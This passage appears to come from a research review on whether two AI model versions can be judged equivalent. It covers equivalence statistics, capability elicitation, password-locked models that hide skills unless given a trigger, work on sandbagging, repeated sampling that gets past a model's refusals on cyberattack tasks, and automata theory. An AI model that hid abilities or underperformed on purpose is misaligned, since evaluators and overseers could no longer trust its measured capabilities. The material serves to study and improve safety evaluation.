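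Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than the other bias benchmarks did. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. If two versions tie on it, that may mainly show they reason equally well.

Across safety benchmarks, the rankings from tests with the same label often correlated only weakly. Desai and colleagues suggest that some of the tests may be bad, or that a word like "bias" may cover several different things, each of which a test could measure properly. Either way, a tie on one safety test is poor evidence of a tie on another with the same label.

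Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Model rankings on knowledge tests and reasoning tests agreed about as well as rankings on two reasoning tests. One likely reason is that bigger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the main "ability" extracted by standard statistical methods seems to be a stand-in for model size. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so a test that mostly tracks size would tend to give two versions of one model similar scores, even if fine-tuning had changed something more specific.

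Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from one model's replies to GSM8K, and the measured accuracy of the same replies rose from 23% to 57%.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a statistical test is easy to misread when two models have similar scores.

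### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

In the usual statistical test, the evaluator assumes that two models are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. If they don't, the result is "no significant difference", which a small test can easily produce even when the models differ.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of 500 questions correctly. The observed difference is zero, but each score is only an estimate. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −5 to +5 points. One model could easily be 3 points better than the other.

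To show equivalence, the evaluator has to reverse the starting assumption and presume that the models differ until the data prove otherwise. In the words of *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), "Equivalence must be demonstrated." The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests:

1. Before testing, fix an equivalence margin, for example 1 point.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new model is worse by the margin or more.
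3. Test the hypothesis that the new model is better by the margin or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses, each at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval is about ±4.2 points, so the evaluator could claim the models are equivalent within 5 points but not within 3.

Proving equivalence within a tight margin takes a very large test. Suppose both models truly score 80%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of proving equivalence within 1 point. This takes (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01², or about 27,000, independent questions for each model. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. A company that only wants to show that a new version is no more capable than the old one doesn't have to test whether it is worse, so it would need about 20,000.

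Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces uncertainty, because only the questions on which they disagree add to it. Singh found that compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 12% of questions. At that rate, proving equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,600 questions, and within 1 point about 10,300. Singh's figures are lower, at 1,855 and 7,420, because the formula behind them gives each of two statistical tests an 80% chance of passing. Both have to pass, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Some popular benchmarks have too few questions to meet even Singh's lower figures. Proving equivalence within 2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, would take 749 questions by Singh's count, and its main set has 448.

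Published claims rarely come close to this standard. Singh audited 16 claims by researchers and companies that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had set a margin in advance. Among 309 comparisons published by one vendor, 17% passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin and 6% showed a significant difference. The data supported neither conclusion in 78%. An evaluator who treated "no significant difference" as a tie would have called all of these inconclusive comparisons equivalent.

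Researchers have to choose the margin themselves. The translation study chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagreed by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to compare eight models at the ceiling of its scale, because that was about a tenth of the gap between those models and the next group. It also reported results for 3 and 7 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, allowed 10 points between the two languages. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed. Four of them also had statistically significant differences between languages, of up to 4.8 points, so a difference can be real and still fall inside the margin.

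Margins like these would be much too loose for many safety results. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 gave a harmful reply to 2.73% of the test requests and Claude Opus 4.1 to 1.24%. Their rates of harmless replies differ by less than 1.5 points, but the failure rate more than halved. If the order had been reversed, the models would have counted as equivalent under a 5-point margin even though the failure rate had more than doubled.

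Two models can pass an equivalence test with a well-chosen margin even if they disagree on 12% of the questions. We would need other methods to compare their whole replies, or to find out what each model could do with better tools or fine-tuning.

### Same training, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equal test scores often behave differently outside the test, even when they come from the same training process. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test examples of the same kind as the training data. Such a test gives no reason to prefer one of these models to another, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices.

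A team mostly from Google trained the same model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes random choices in training such as the starting weights. They compared the copies on held-out data and on "stress tests", whose inputs deliberately differ from the training data. Fifty copies of an image classifier all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The team also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

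The researchers found the same thing in language models. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times from scratch, and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences where stereotypes about who does which job could mislead a model. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the model's accuracy was almost no help in predicting that correlation.

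In a more familiar problem, the training data give every model the same fault, so testing one of several identically trained models would reveal the fault in all of them. With underspecification, identically trained models can fail in different ways, so each one needs its own stress tests.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for deliberately training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It also notes that a good result on unfamiliar data can be an accident, so the model could still fail on other kinds of input. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the problem for fine-tuned language models with two seeds that both give 60% accuracy, while only 20% of the individual predictions overlap. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training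 runs of small language models, nine extra seeds for each of five sizes, which let them identify unusual runs.

There is some evidence that the problem shrinks as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far apart the next-word probabilities of differently seeded models were during training. Late in training, the larger models' predictions converged again, but the smaller models' did not. This is only mildly reassuring, because successive versions of a commercial model differ by much more than a seed. Predictions also converged faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones, and a fixed evaluation suite is least likely to include rare inputs.

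## How much more can a model do under stronger elicitation?

Equal scores show only that two models did equally well with the help the evaluators gave them. Evaluators can try to elicit more from a model without changing its weights by using better prompts, repeated sampling or scaffolds. They can also train it on worked examples or on rewards for correct answers, which changes the weights and so requires access to them or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Measured gains range from zero to the recovery of an entire hidden skill, depending on the method and the task.

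### Better prompts

Changing the prompt is easy, and the earlier chess and MMLU results show that it can matter a lot. But even a carefully tuned prompt can leave most of an ability unused. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models that had been through basic training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Using a prompt that Anthropic uses to make such models behave like assistants, they asked the models to judge whether solutions to math problems were correct, whether claims were true, and which of two replies was better. The models often did no better than random guessing. After fine-tuning, the same models did about as well on the first two tasks as versions trained on the correct answers. An evaluator who had tried only the prompt could have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks.

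A prompt can also bring in outside help. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model asks a more capable one yes/no questions and uses the replies to improve its answer. With ten questions or fewer, the small models closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten yes/no replies carry at most ten bits of information, so when the answer is a long program or proof, it is fair to conclude that the small model nearly had it already. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, two yes/no replies are enough to identify the answer.

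Evaluators therefore need a rule for how much a prompt may contribute. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if the model shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. If the task is to translate French words, an evaluator may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary in the prompt.

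### Repeated sampling and longer runs

Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, as the Access@k figures showed, but this only helps if the person can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy when the output is a program that either runs or crashes, but hard when it is a report of a suspected security flaw.

Repetition also gets around occasional refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the cyberattack skills of models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task but answered after a few more attempts.

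In the same tests, two models performed about equally on short tasks but not on a long one. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. AISI then ran both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5.

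AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it has trouble sticking with a long plan. AISI also found that raising the limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, on a slightly larger set of tasks, did not change which closed models the open ones matched. In this case, the longer test separated models that still matched on the short tasks with a higher token limit.

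### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold can greatly raise a weak model's score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which then took tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. GPT-5.4-mini scored about 0.49 out of 1 without a scaffold. It scored higher in all 72 runs with one, by 0.275 on average, and reached 0.912 with the best scaffold. Stronger target models gain less because they make fewer mistakes that a scaffold could fix, and the scaffold may spoil answers they already get right.

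A scaffold's effect also varies by model. In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed results from a public leaderboard that runs 18 models on tests of computer-based work, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the particular test. On GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, switching to the specialized scaffold made some models more accurate and others less accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently improved accuracy and cut costs. On most of the tests, the ranking of the models changed substantially with the scaffold. Two models that score the same with one scaffold may therefore score very differently with another.

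In the strongest cases, the right scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to two years of falling prices. All of these gains are measured against one general-purpose scaffold, and they would have looked larger against a worse one. Some of the specialized scaffolds may also fit their own test too closely to work elsewhere.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common scale for improvements made after training, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how much extra computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some of the techniques in that review improved models as much as training them with 10 to 100 times the compute would have.

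Extra work on scaffolds can also achieve very little. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether its own simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In METR's ReAct scaffold, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In its Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the top-rated action. Many people suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models.

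METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither tool clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed. These results don't prove that the scaffolds are equivalent, because METR did not set an equivalence margin in advance. The test may also have been slightly unfair to the commercial tools, because METR's versions of them were rough and people normally use these tools interactively.

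In the leaderboard data, however, Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The two results are compatible if METR's scaffolds already suited its tasks and the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold suited CORE-Bench badly. The gain from a better scaffold depends on how good the old one was, so a claim like "scaffolding adds 10 points" means little unless it also describes the old scaffold.

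METR (2024) compared scaffolding with further training by testing several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing a broken server or building a simple website. GPT-4 solved 5% of them after basic training alone. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had the model generate eight actions at every step and take the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. With these changes it solved 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

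METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model's performance dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the 5% model, so OpenAI's training may have added less than it seems. METR also could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it did not test dangerous tasks. Developers have less reason to optimize models for those, so there may be more left to gain on them.

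### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, and reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Its showcase examples included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, both operating systems. Two security companies then tested whether ordinary models could find the same flaws and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

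The first was AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), its founder, Fort, gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contained each flaw, with some context and sometimes a hint about what to look for. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one with 3.6 billion active weights. Only one model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, another explained part of it, and one labeled the code secure.

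A reader then pointed out that one of the successful models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested the other models on the repaired code too. Of the six that he ran three times each, only one labeled it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports a flaw in all code would have had a perfect score on the original test, so the eight-way tie is little evidence of how well these models tell safe code from flawed code.

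Semgrep, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, gave the models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each, giving them the whole source file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 gave the right flaw as its main finding in two of eight runs, and the other four models never did. On the OpenBSD file, only one of the 40 runs put the right function first, and its explanation was incomplete.

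Semgrep also repeated the test with only the flawed function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified how the FreeBSD flaw worked in all eight runs. For the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each gave a full explanation in one run. DeepSeek R1 described every part of the flaw in one run but then concluded that the code was safe.

The two companies' measurements mostly agree, but the companies differ on what counts as finding a flaw. AISLE measured whether a model can explain a flaw after someone has pointed to it, while Semgrep measured whether a model can pick one out of a file after a simple request. Fort's own caveats describe AISLE's results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

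Fort then tried to do without the pointing. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a scanner that runs three steps on every file in a program:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, covering where outside data enters and which parts of memory have a fixed size.
2. The model looks for flaws, using the briefing and worked examples of common types of flaw.
3. The model reviews each suspected flaw several times, and can search the rest of the code while doing so.

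Fort ran six models three times each on the 1,653-line FreeBSD file. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file they correctly did not report it. GPT-5.4 was in both companies' tests, so its results show the effect of the set-up fairly directly.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|
| Whole file, plain request (Semgrep) | 2 of 8 runs |
| Whole file, three-step scanner (Fort) | 3 of 3 runs |
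| Flawed function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 runs |

These numbers are small, and the companies did not score the answers in exactly the same way. Fort also knew what the flaw was and had tuned the scanner's prompts for its general type, errors in how C programs handle memory. But hindsight can't explain all of the scanner's success. When Fort ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, it produced hundreds of reports, and a review of the 30 to 40 most promising found some new bugs that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. Fort does not report a whole-file test on the OpenBSD flaw. Fort also expects the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

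An outside test shows that a single run can mislead. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who sells courses on building such systems, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open models. Both appeared to miss the flaw. One dismissed it because of a safety check that does not exist in the code, but found it in all 17 repeat scans of the flawed file. The other found the flaw but dropped it at the review step. In repeats of that step, the finding survived 11 of 14 times.

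False alarms were harder to get rid of. The first model's scan ended with 30 reports, of which clearbluejar judged only one to be a real defect, and that one was not the famous FreeBSD flaw. Asking the same model whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 reports to five. In a separate check, this extra step kept the FreeBSD flaw every time.

Many cheap models therefore seem able to recognize the FreeBSD flaw, but they mostly miss it when given a whole file and a plain request. The evidence that they can recognize the OpenBSD flaw is much weaker, and none of these tests measured whether a model could turn a flaw into a working attack. Both companies also had something to gain from their conclusions. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. Semgrep concludes that AI works best after a conventional scanner has narrowed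 the search, and it sells such a scanner.

### Fine-tuning on examples

If a model fails a test after fine-tuning, the evaluator can't normally tell whether it lacks the skill or the fine-tuning was poor. To find out how well fine-tuning works, researchers need models with hidden skills that they put there themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by locking skills behind a password:

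1. Take a capable model, such as a 7-billion-weight coding model from DeepSeek, and a much weaker one, such as Pythia 1B.
2. Train the capable model to answer well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise to imitate the weaker model's poor answers.
3. Fine-tune the locked model on a few good answers, without using the password, and measure how much of the hidden performance returns.

On a set of competition math problems, locking cut accuracy from around 45% to around 3%. Putting worked examples in the prompt did not help, and neither did simple tricks for getting around a model's safety training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, probably because a multiple-choice answer is a single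 letter and teaches the model very little.

Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on examples from only one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. This mostly held even when each area had its own password. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked model above Llama's own level. But it often left the model far below its full ability, however many examples the researchers used. They point out that this weakens an evaluation Anthropic published in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous skills.

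*The Elicitation Game* (2025) found that the best elicitation method depended on the task. It compared ordinary password-locked models with a new kind made using circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts brought out the real ability of both kinds, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs, failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have badly underrated those models. Combining several techniques helped, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

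Prompting failed in 2024 but succeeded in 2025, which suggests that the result depends on how well the researchers locked the model, as well as on the elicitation method. Fine-tuned locks may also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that applied a series of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward, though the total was still small. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Researchers have since begun building test models that resist both prompting and training, as in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

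### Reinforcement learning

When nobody can write good example answers but people can still check whether an answer is right, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on their locked models. In each of the 50 rounds of their simplest version, the model wrote 640 answers and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64.

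Training that rewarded right answers recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and on explaining errors in code. It did much worse on math when the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which almost never solves such problems, so there were hardly any right answers to reward. When the locked model produced random text, it learned nothing. Training ran for 50 rounds of 640 answers, or 32,000 attempts, so a model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries would probably never get a reward.

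Hidden abilities in real models could be even harder to elicit. The weak model being imitated had learned from the strong model's answers, which left some traces of good behavior for the rewards to reinforce. A naturally hidden ability might leave no such traces. But AI companies can run far more than 32,000 attempts, so a failure at this scale is only weak evidence about what a developer could achieve.

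### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples and it then passes a test, the training may have taught it a new skill rather than brought out one it already had. The difference matters for safety because a person with little data or computing power can bring out an existing skill, while teaching a new one takes much more of both.

Test scores can't settle the question, because a model with a latent skill and a model without it can match both before and after training. The difference is in how much the model had to learn from the examples along the way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits:

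1. Before the model trains on each example, record how surprising it finds the correct answer. If the model gave that answer a probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit.
2. Train on the example, move on to the next one, and add up the surprise over all *n* examples.
3. After training, measure the average surprise on new examples of the same kind. Multiply it by *n* and subtract the result from the total.

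The remainder, called the excess description length, is the information that the model absorbed from the examples and can use on new questions. If the training answers are random, this remainder is about zero, however long training lasts.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes/no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first model reaches 0.1 after five examples, so its excess, the total loss above its final level, is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its loss averages 0.45 bits above its final level, and its excess is 450 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn a hundred times as much.

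Experiments with real models fit this picture. *Bits That Count* (2026) measured the excess on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

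Another way to limit how much a model can learn is to let training change only a few of its weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers chose these weights at random. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half the gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each weight takes up 32 bits, a hundred weights hold 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is too little to hold the knowledge needed for a new subject, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the rest of the model.

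Those few weights may have learned only the expected answer format, though, rather than a skill. A model that has only been pretrained often fails a test because it doesn't give its answers in the expected form, and it can learn that form from very little data. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format can produce rapid early progress that looks like a sudden gain in ability, and they recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

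The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can reveal a skill comes from training without any correct answers. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Wen and colleagues had the model label the training examples. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and which obeys simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right. They then fine-tuned the model on these labels. Since the model was never given the correct answers, nearly all of the skill must have already been in the model. The same method trained the model to guess whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. It got 80% right, the same as with correct labels, while people got about 60%.

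As a check, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model could not have learned beforehand. The method did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem, as expected if it can only elicit abilities the model already has.

Comparisons with control models can provide similar evidence. In the Korean experiment described earlier, the model that had previously learned Korean relearned it much faster than a control model learned it for the first time. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), small models likewise learned a new task faster if they already had a closely related skill.

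These measurements don't give a sharp boundary. A model that knows a lot of chemistry but not one particular procedure might need more examples than a locked model, but far fewer than a model that knows no chemistry. The measurement in bits also depends on the training method, so two models can be compared fairly only if they are trained in the same way. It can also miss narrow skills. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of the test questions adds only about 0.01 bits per question to the average improvement, so an evaluator has to test a dangerous specialty separately.

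To compare two versions of a model, an evaluator should fine-tune both on the same small sets of examples and measure how quickly each learns. If the new version masters a task after ten examples and the old one needs 10,000, the two are not equivalent. This comparison covers only skills for which someone has prepared examples.

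## When does computer science call two programs equivalent?

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied how to tell whether two machines whose insides they cannot see differ on untested inputs. Under some conditions, they can prove from a finite number of tests that the machines will agree on every possible input. Their definitions of equivalence always depend on an observer, so two systems can be equivalent for one observer and different for another who can interact with them in more ways.

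### Machines in closed boxes

In 1956 Edward Moore published thought experiments about a machine in a closed box. The machine, now called a Moore machine, has a finite number of internal states. An experimenter feeds it input symbols one at a time. After each symbol, the machine moves to a new state or stays in the same one, and it shows an output that depends on its state. In the related Mealy machine, the output also depends on the latest input. Two states are equivalent if every input sequence, however long, produces the same outputs from both. Two machines are equivalent if their starting states are.

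Moore distinguished between experiments on one copy of a machine and experiments on several identical copies. With one copy, an input can destroy the information the experimenter wanted, because it changes the machine's state, perhaps irreversibly. Moore described a machine whose states all differ from each other, although no experiment on a single copy can reveal which state it started in. This is less of a problem for people who test language models, because every new conversation gives them a fresh copy.

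Moore proved that no experiment can identify a completely unknown machine, even with unlimited copies of it. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, some other machine behaves as expected for the first N inputs and differently after that. It passes every test but isn't equivalent. Testers therefore have to assume something about the machine for any finite set of tests to be enough.

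*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a machine that reads the letters a and b and answers yes whenever the second-to-last letter was an a. The machine gives the same answers after "bbab" as after "ab", whatever letters come next. After "a", one more letter produces a yes, but after "b" it produces a no. All possible input histories fall into four groups, depending on whether each of the last two letters was an a, so the machine needs four states.

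The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from work by John Myhill and Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958), generalizes this. It puts two histories in the same group if no continuation separates them. A machine with finitely many states can do the job only if there are finitely many groups, and the smallest such machine has exactly one state for each group. The tests an observer could run from outside therefore determine how many states the machine needs.

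The theorem gives a quick lower bound for language models. Suppose a model can repeat any ten-token passage on request. Then no two passages belong in the same group, because "repeat that" separates them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, such passages, so the model has at least that many states. (It doesn't have to store them all. Its state is the text of the conversation so far.)

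### Tests that a system may pass or must pass

Moore's machine always responds to the same inputs in the same way, but programs that run side by side and exchange messages often don't, because the result can depend on which one acts first. *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) defines two such programs as equivalent with respect to a set of tests if they pass exactly the same tests in that set. Any claim of this kind of equivalence, called test-relative equivalence, therefore has to specify the tests. De Nicola and Hennessy thought that the nature of the programs should suggest which tests to use. If timing matters to a program, for example, the tests should be able to measure time.

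"Passing" a test needs two definitions when a program's results can vary between runs. A program may pass a test if at least one possible run succeeds, and must pass it if every possible run succeeds. Suppose one vending machine accepts a coin and then lets the customer press either the tea button or the coffee button. A second machine accepts the coin, internally selects tea or coffee, and disables the other button. The test is to insert a coin, press the coffee button and get a coffee. Both machines may pass, but only the first must pass. They are therefore equivalent if we compare only the tests they may pass, but not if we also compare the tests they must pass.

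Safety assessors need both definitions. They want to know whether a model may succeed when they test a dangerous skill, and whether it must refuse when they test refusals. De Nicola and Hennessy began with one-sided comparisons, in which one program passes every test that the other passes, and called two programs equivalent when this holds in both directions. A company makes a one-sided comparison when it claims that a new model is no more capable than the old one, meaning that the old model may complete every dangerous task that the new model may complete.

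Two programs that pass the same tests on their own can also behave differently inside a larger system. For example, one vending machine part might offer tea, while another takes a silent internal step and then offers tea. No customer could tell them apart. The difference appears when each is built into a machine that also sells coffee and stops offering one drink once it has committed to the other. A customer who presses the coffee button always gets coffee from the machine with the first part, but the silent step in the second part may commit its machine to tea before the customer presses anything. De Nicola and Hennessy therefore defined a stricter relation, which requires two programs to stay equivalent in every larger program that could contain them. A developer who tests two models in one scaffold has not shown that they would stay equivalent in the systems customers will build around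 them.

Taken literally, the two definitions don't work for language models that sample their replies. Unless the software cuts off unlikely words, such a model gives every possible text some probability, so it may produce any text and there is almost nothing it must produce. Every such model would then be equivalent to every other. Comparing them requires probabilities, which Access@k and Reliable@k use. In 1992, Wang and Larsen extended may and must testing to programs that make random choices, and *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*, by Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues, took up two problems they left open. Roughly, the may comparison now uses a program's highest chance of passing a test, and the must comparison uses its lowest. These chances can differ because some choices have no known probability, such as which of several versions of a model a service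 uses.

Bisimulation is stricter than testing equivalence. Whatever move one system makes, the other must have a matching move, and the states they reach must match in the same way. Bisimulation can therefore distinguish systems that make the same choice at different times. Suppose one machine picks tea or coffee at random when the coin goes in, and another does so when the customer presses a button marked "drink". De Nicola and Hennessy's tests can't separate these machines, but bisimulation does, because after the coin goes in only the second machine still has both drinks available. An observer could see the difference by copying each machine at that point and pressing the button on every copy. Copies of the first machine would all give the same drink, while copies of the second could give different ones.

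Users of a chat model can do this kind of copying by going back to the middle of a conversation and continuing it again. Suppose a user asks the model to think of an animal for them to guess. A plain language model has nowhere to keep a choice except the visible text, so it may "reveal" a different animal each time the user replays the ending. A model that writes its choice in hidden reasoning, and keeps that reasoning, will reveal the same animal each time. In a single game, the two models could look identical.

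Whether two programs count as equivalent depends as much on what an observer can see as on what they can do. Robin Milner, whose notation for interacting programs De Nicola and Hennessy used, gave an example in which an experimenter cannot tell two machines apart. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) objects that this happens only because the machines are designed to answer only yes or no, which hides the difference. Similarly, a service that returns only a model's text reveals less than one that also returns the probability of each word.

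### A lock with a million codes

Suppose an electronic lock has ten digit keys and opens only for one six-digit code. A second lock looks the same but never opens. Both locks stay shut on every input of five digits or fewer, so a tester could try all 111,110 of those without telling the locks apart. The locks differ on just one of the million six-digit codes. A tester who tries the codes one by one needs 500,000 attempts on average to find it, and has to try nearly all of them to be sure that a lock never opens. Moore used machines of this kind, and they are the standard example of why testing a closed box is hard.

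The password-locked models described earlier work this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible six-token passwords. Fine-tuning often bypassed the lock, but someone who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model.

Most differences between two versions of a model are much easier to find than the lock, which is the worst case. If only one version has learned Welsh, almost any Welsh prompt will show it, and a tester who samples prompts at random can bound how often a common kind of difference occurs. The tester has to rule out a lock to claim that two models agree on all prompts, but not to make a claim about typical use.

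### How finitely many tests can prove equivalence

Testers can do much better than trying every input if they know that the machine in the box is not much bigger than the one they expect. In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently found what people now call the W-method. It needs a full description of the expected machine and a closed box that the tester can reset. The tester then builds the tests as follows:

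1. Find input sequences that reach every state of the expected machine. For the machine that checks the second-to-last letter, these are the empty sequence, a, aa and ab.
2. Find sequences that tell all of those states apart. Here the empty sequence (just looking at the current answer) and the single letter a are enough.
3. Choose a number k, the most extra states that the machine in the box could have.
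4. Join the pieces in every possible way: a sequence from step 1, then any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, then a sequence from step 2.

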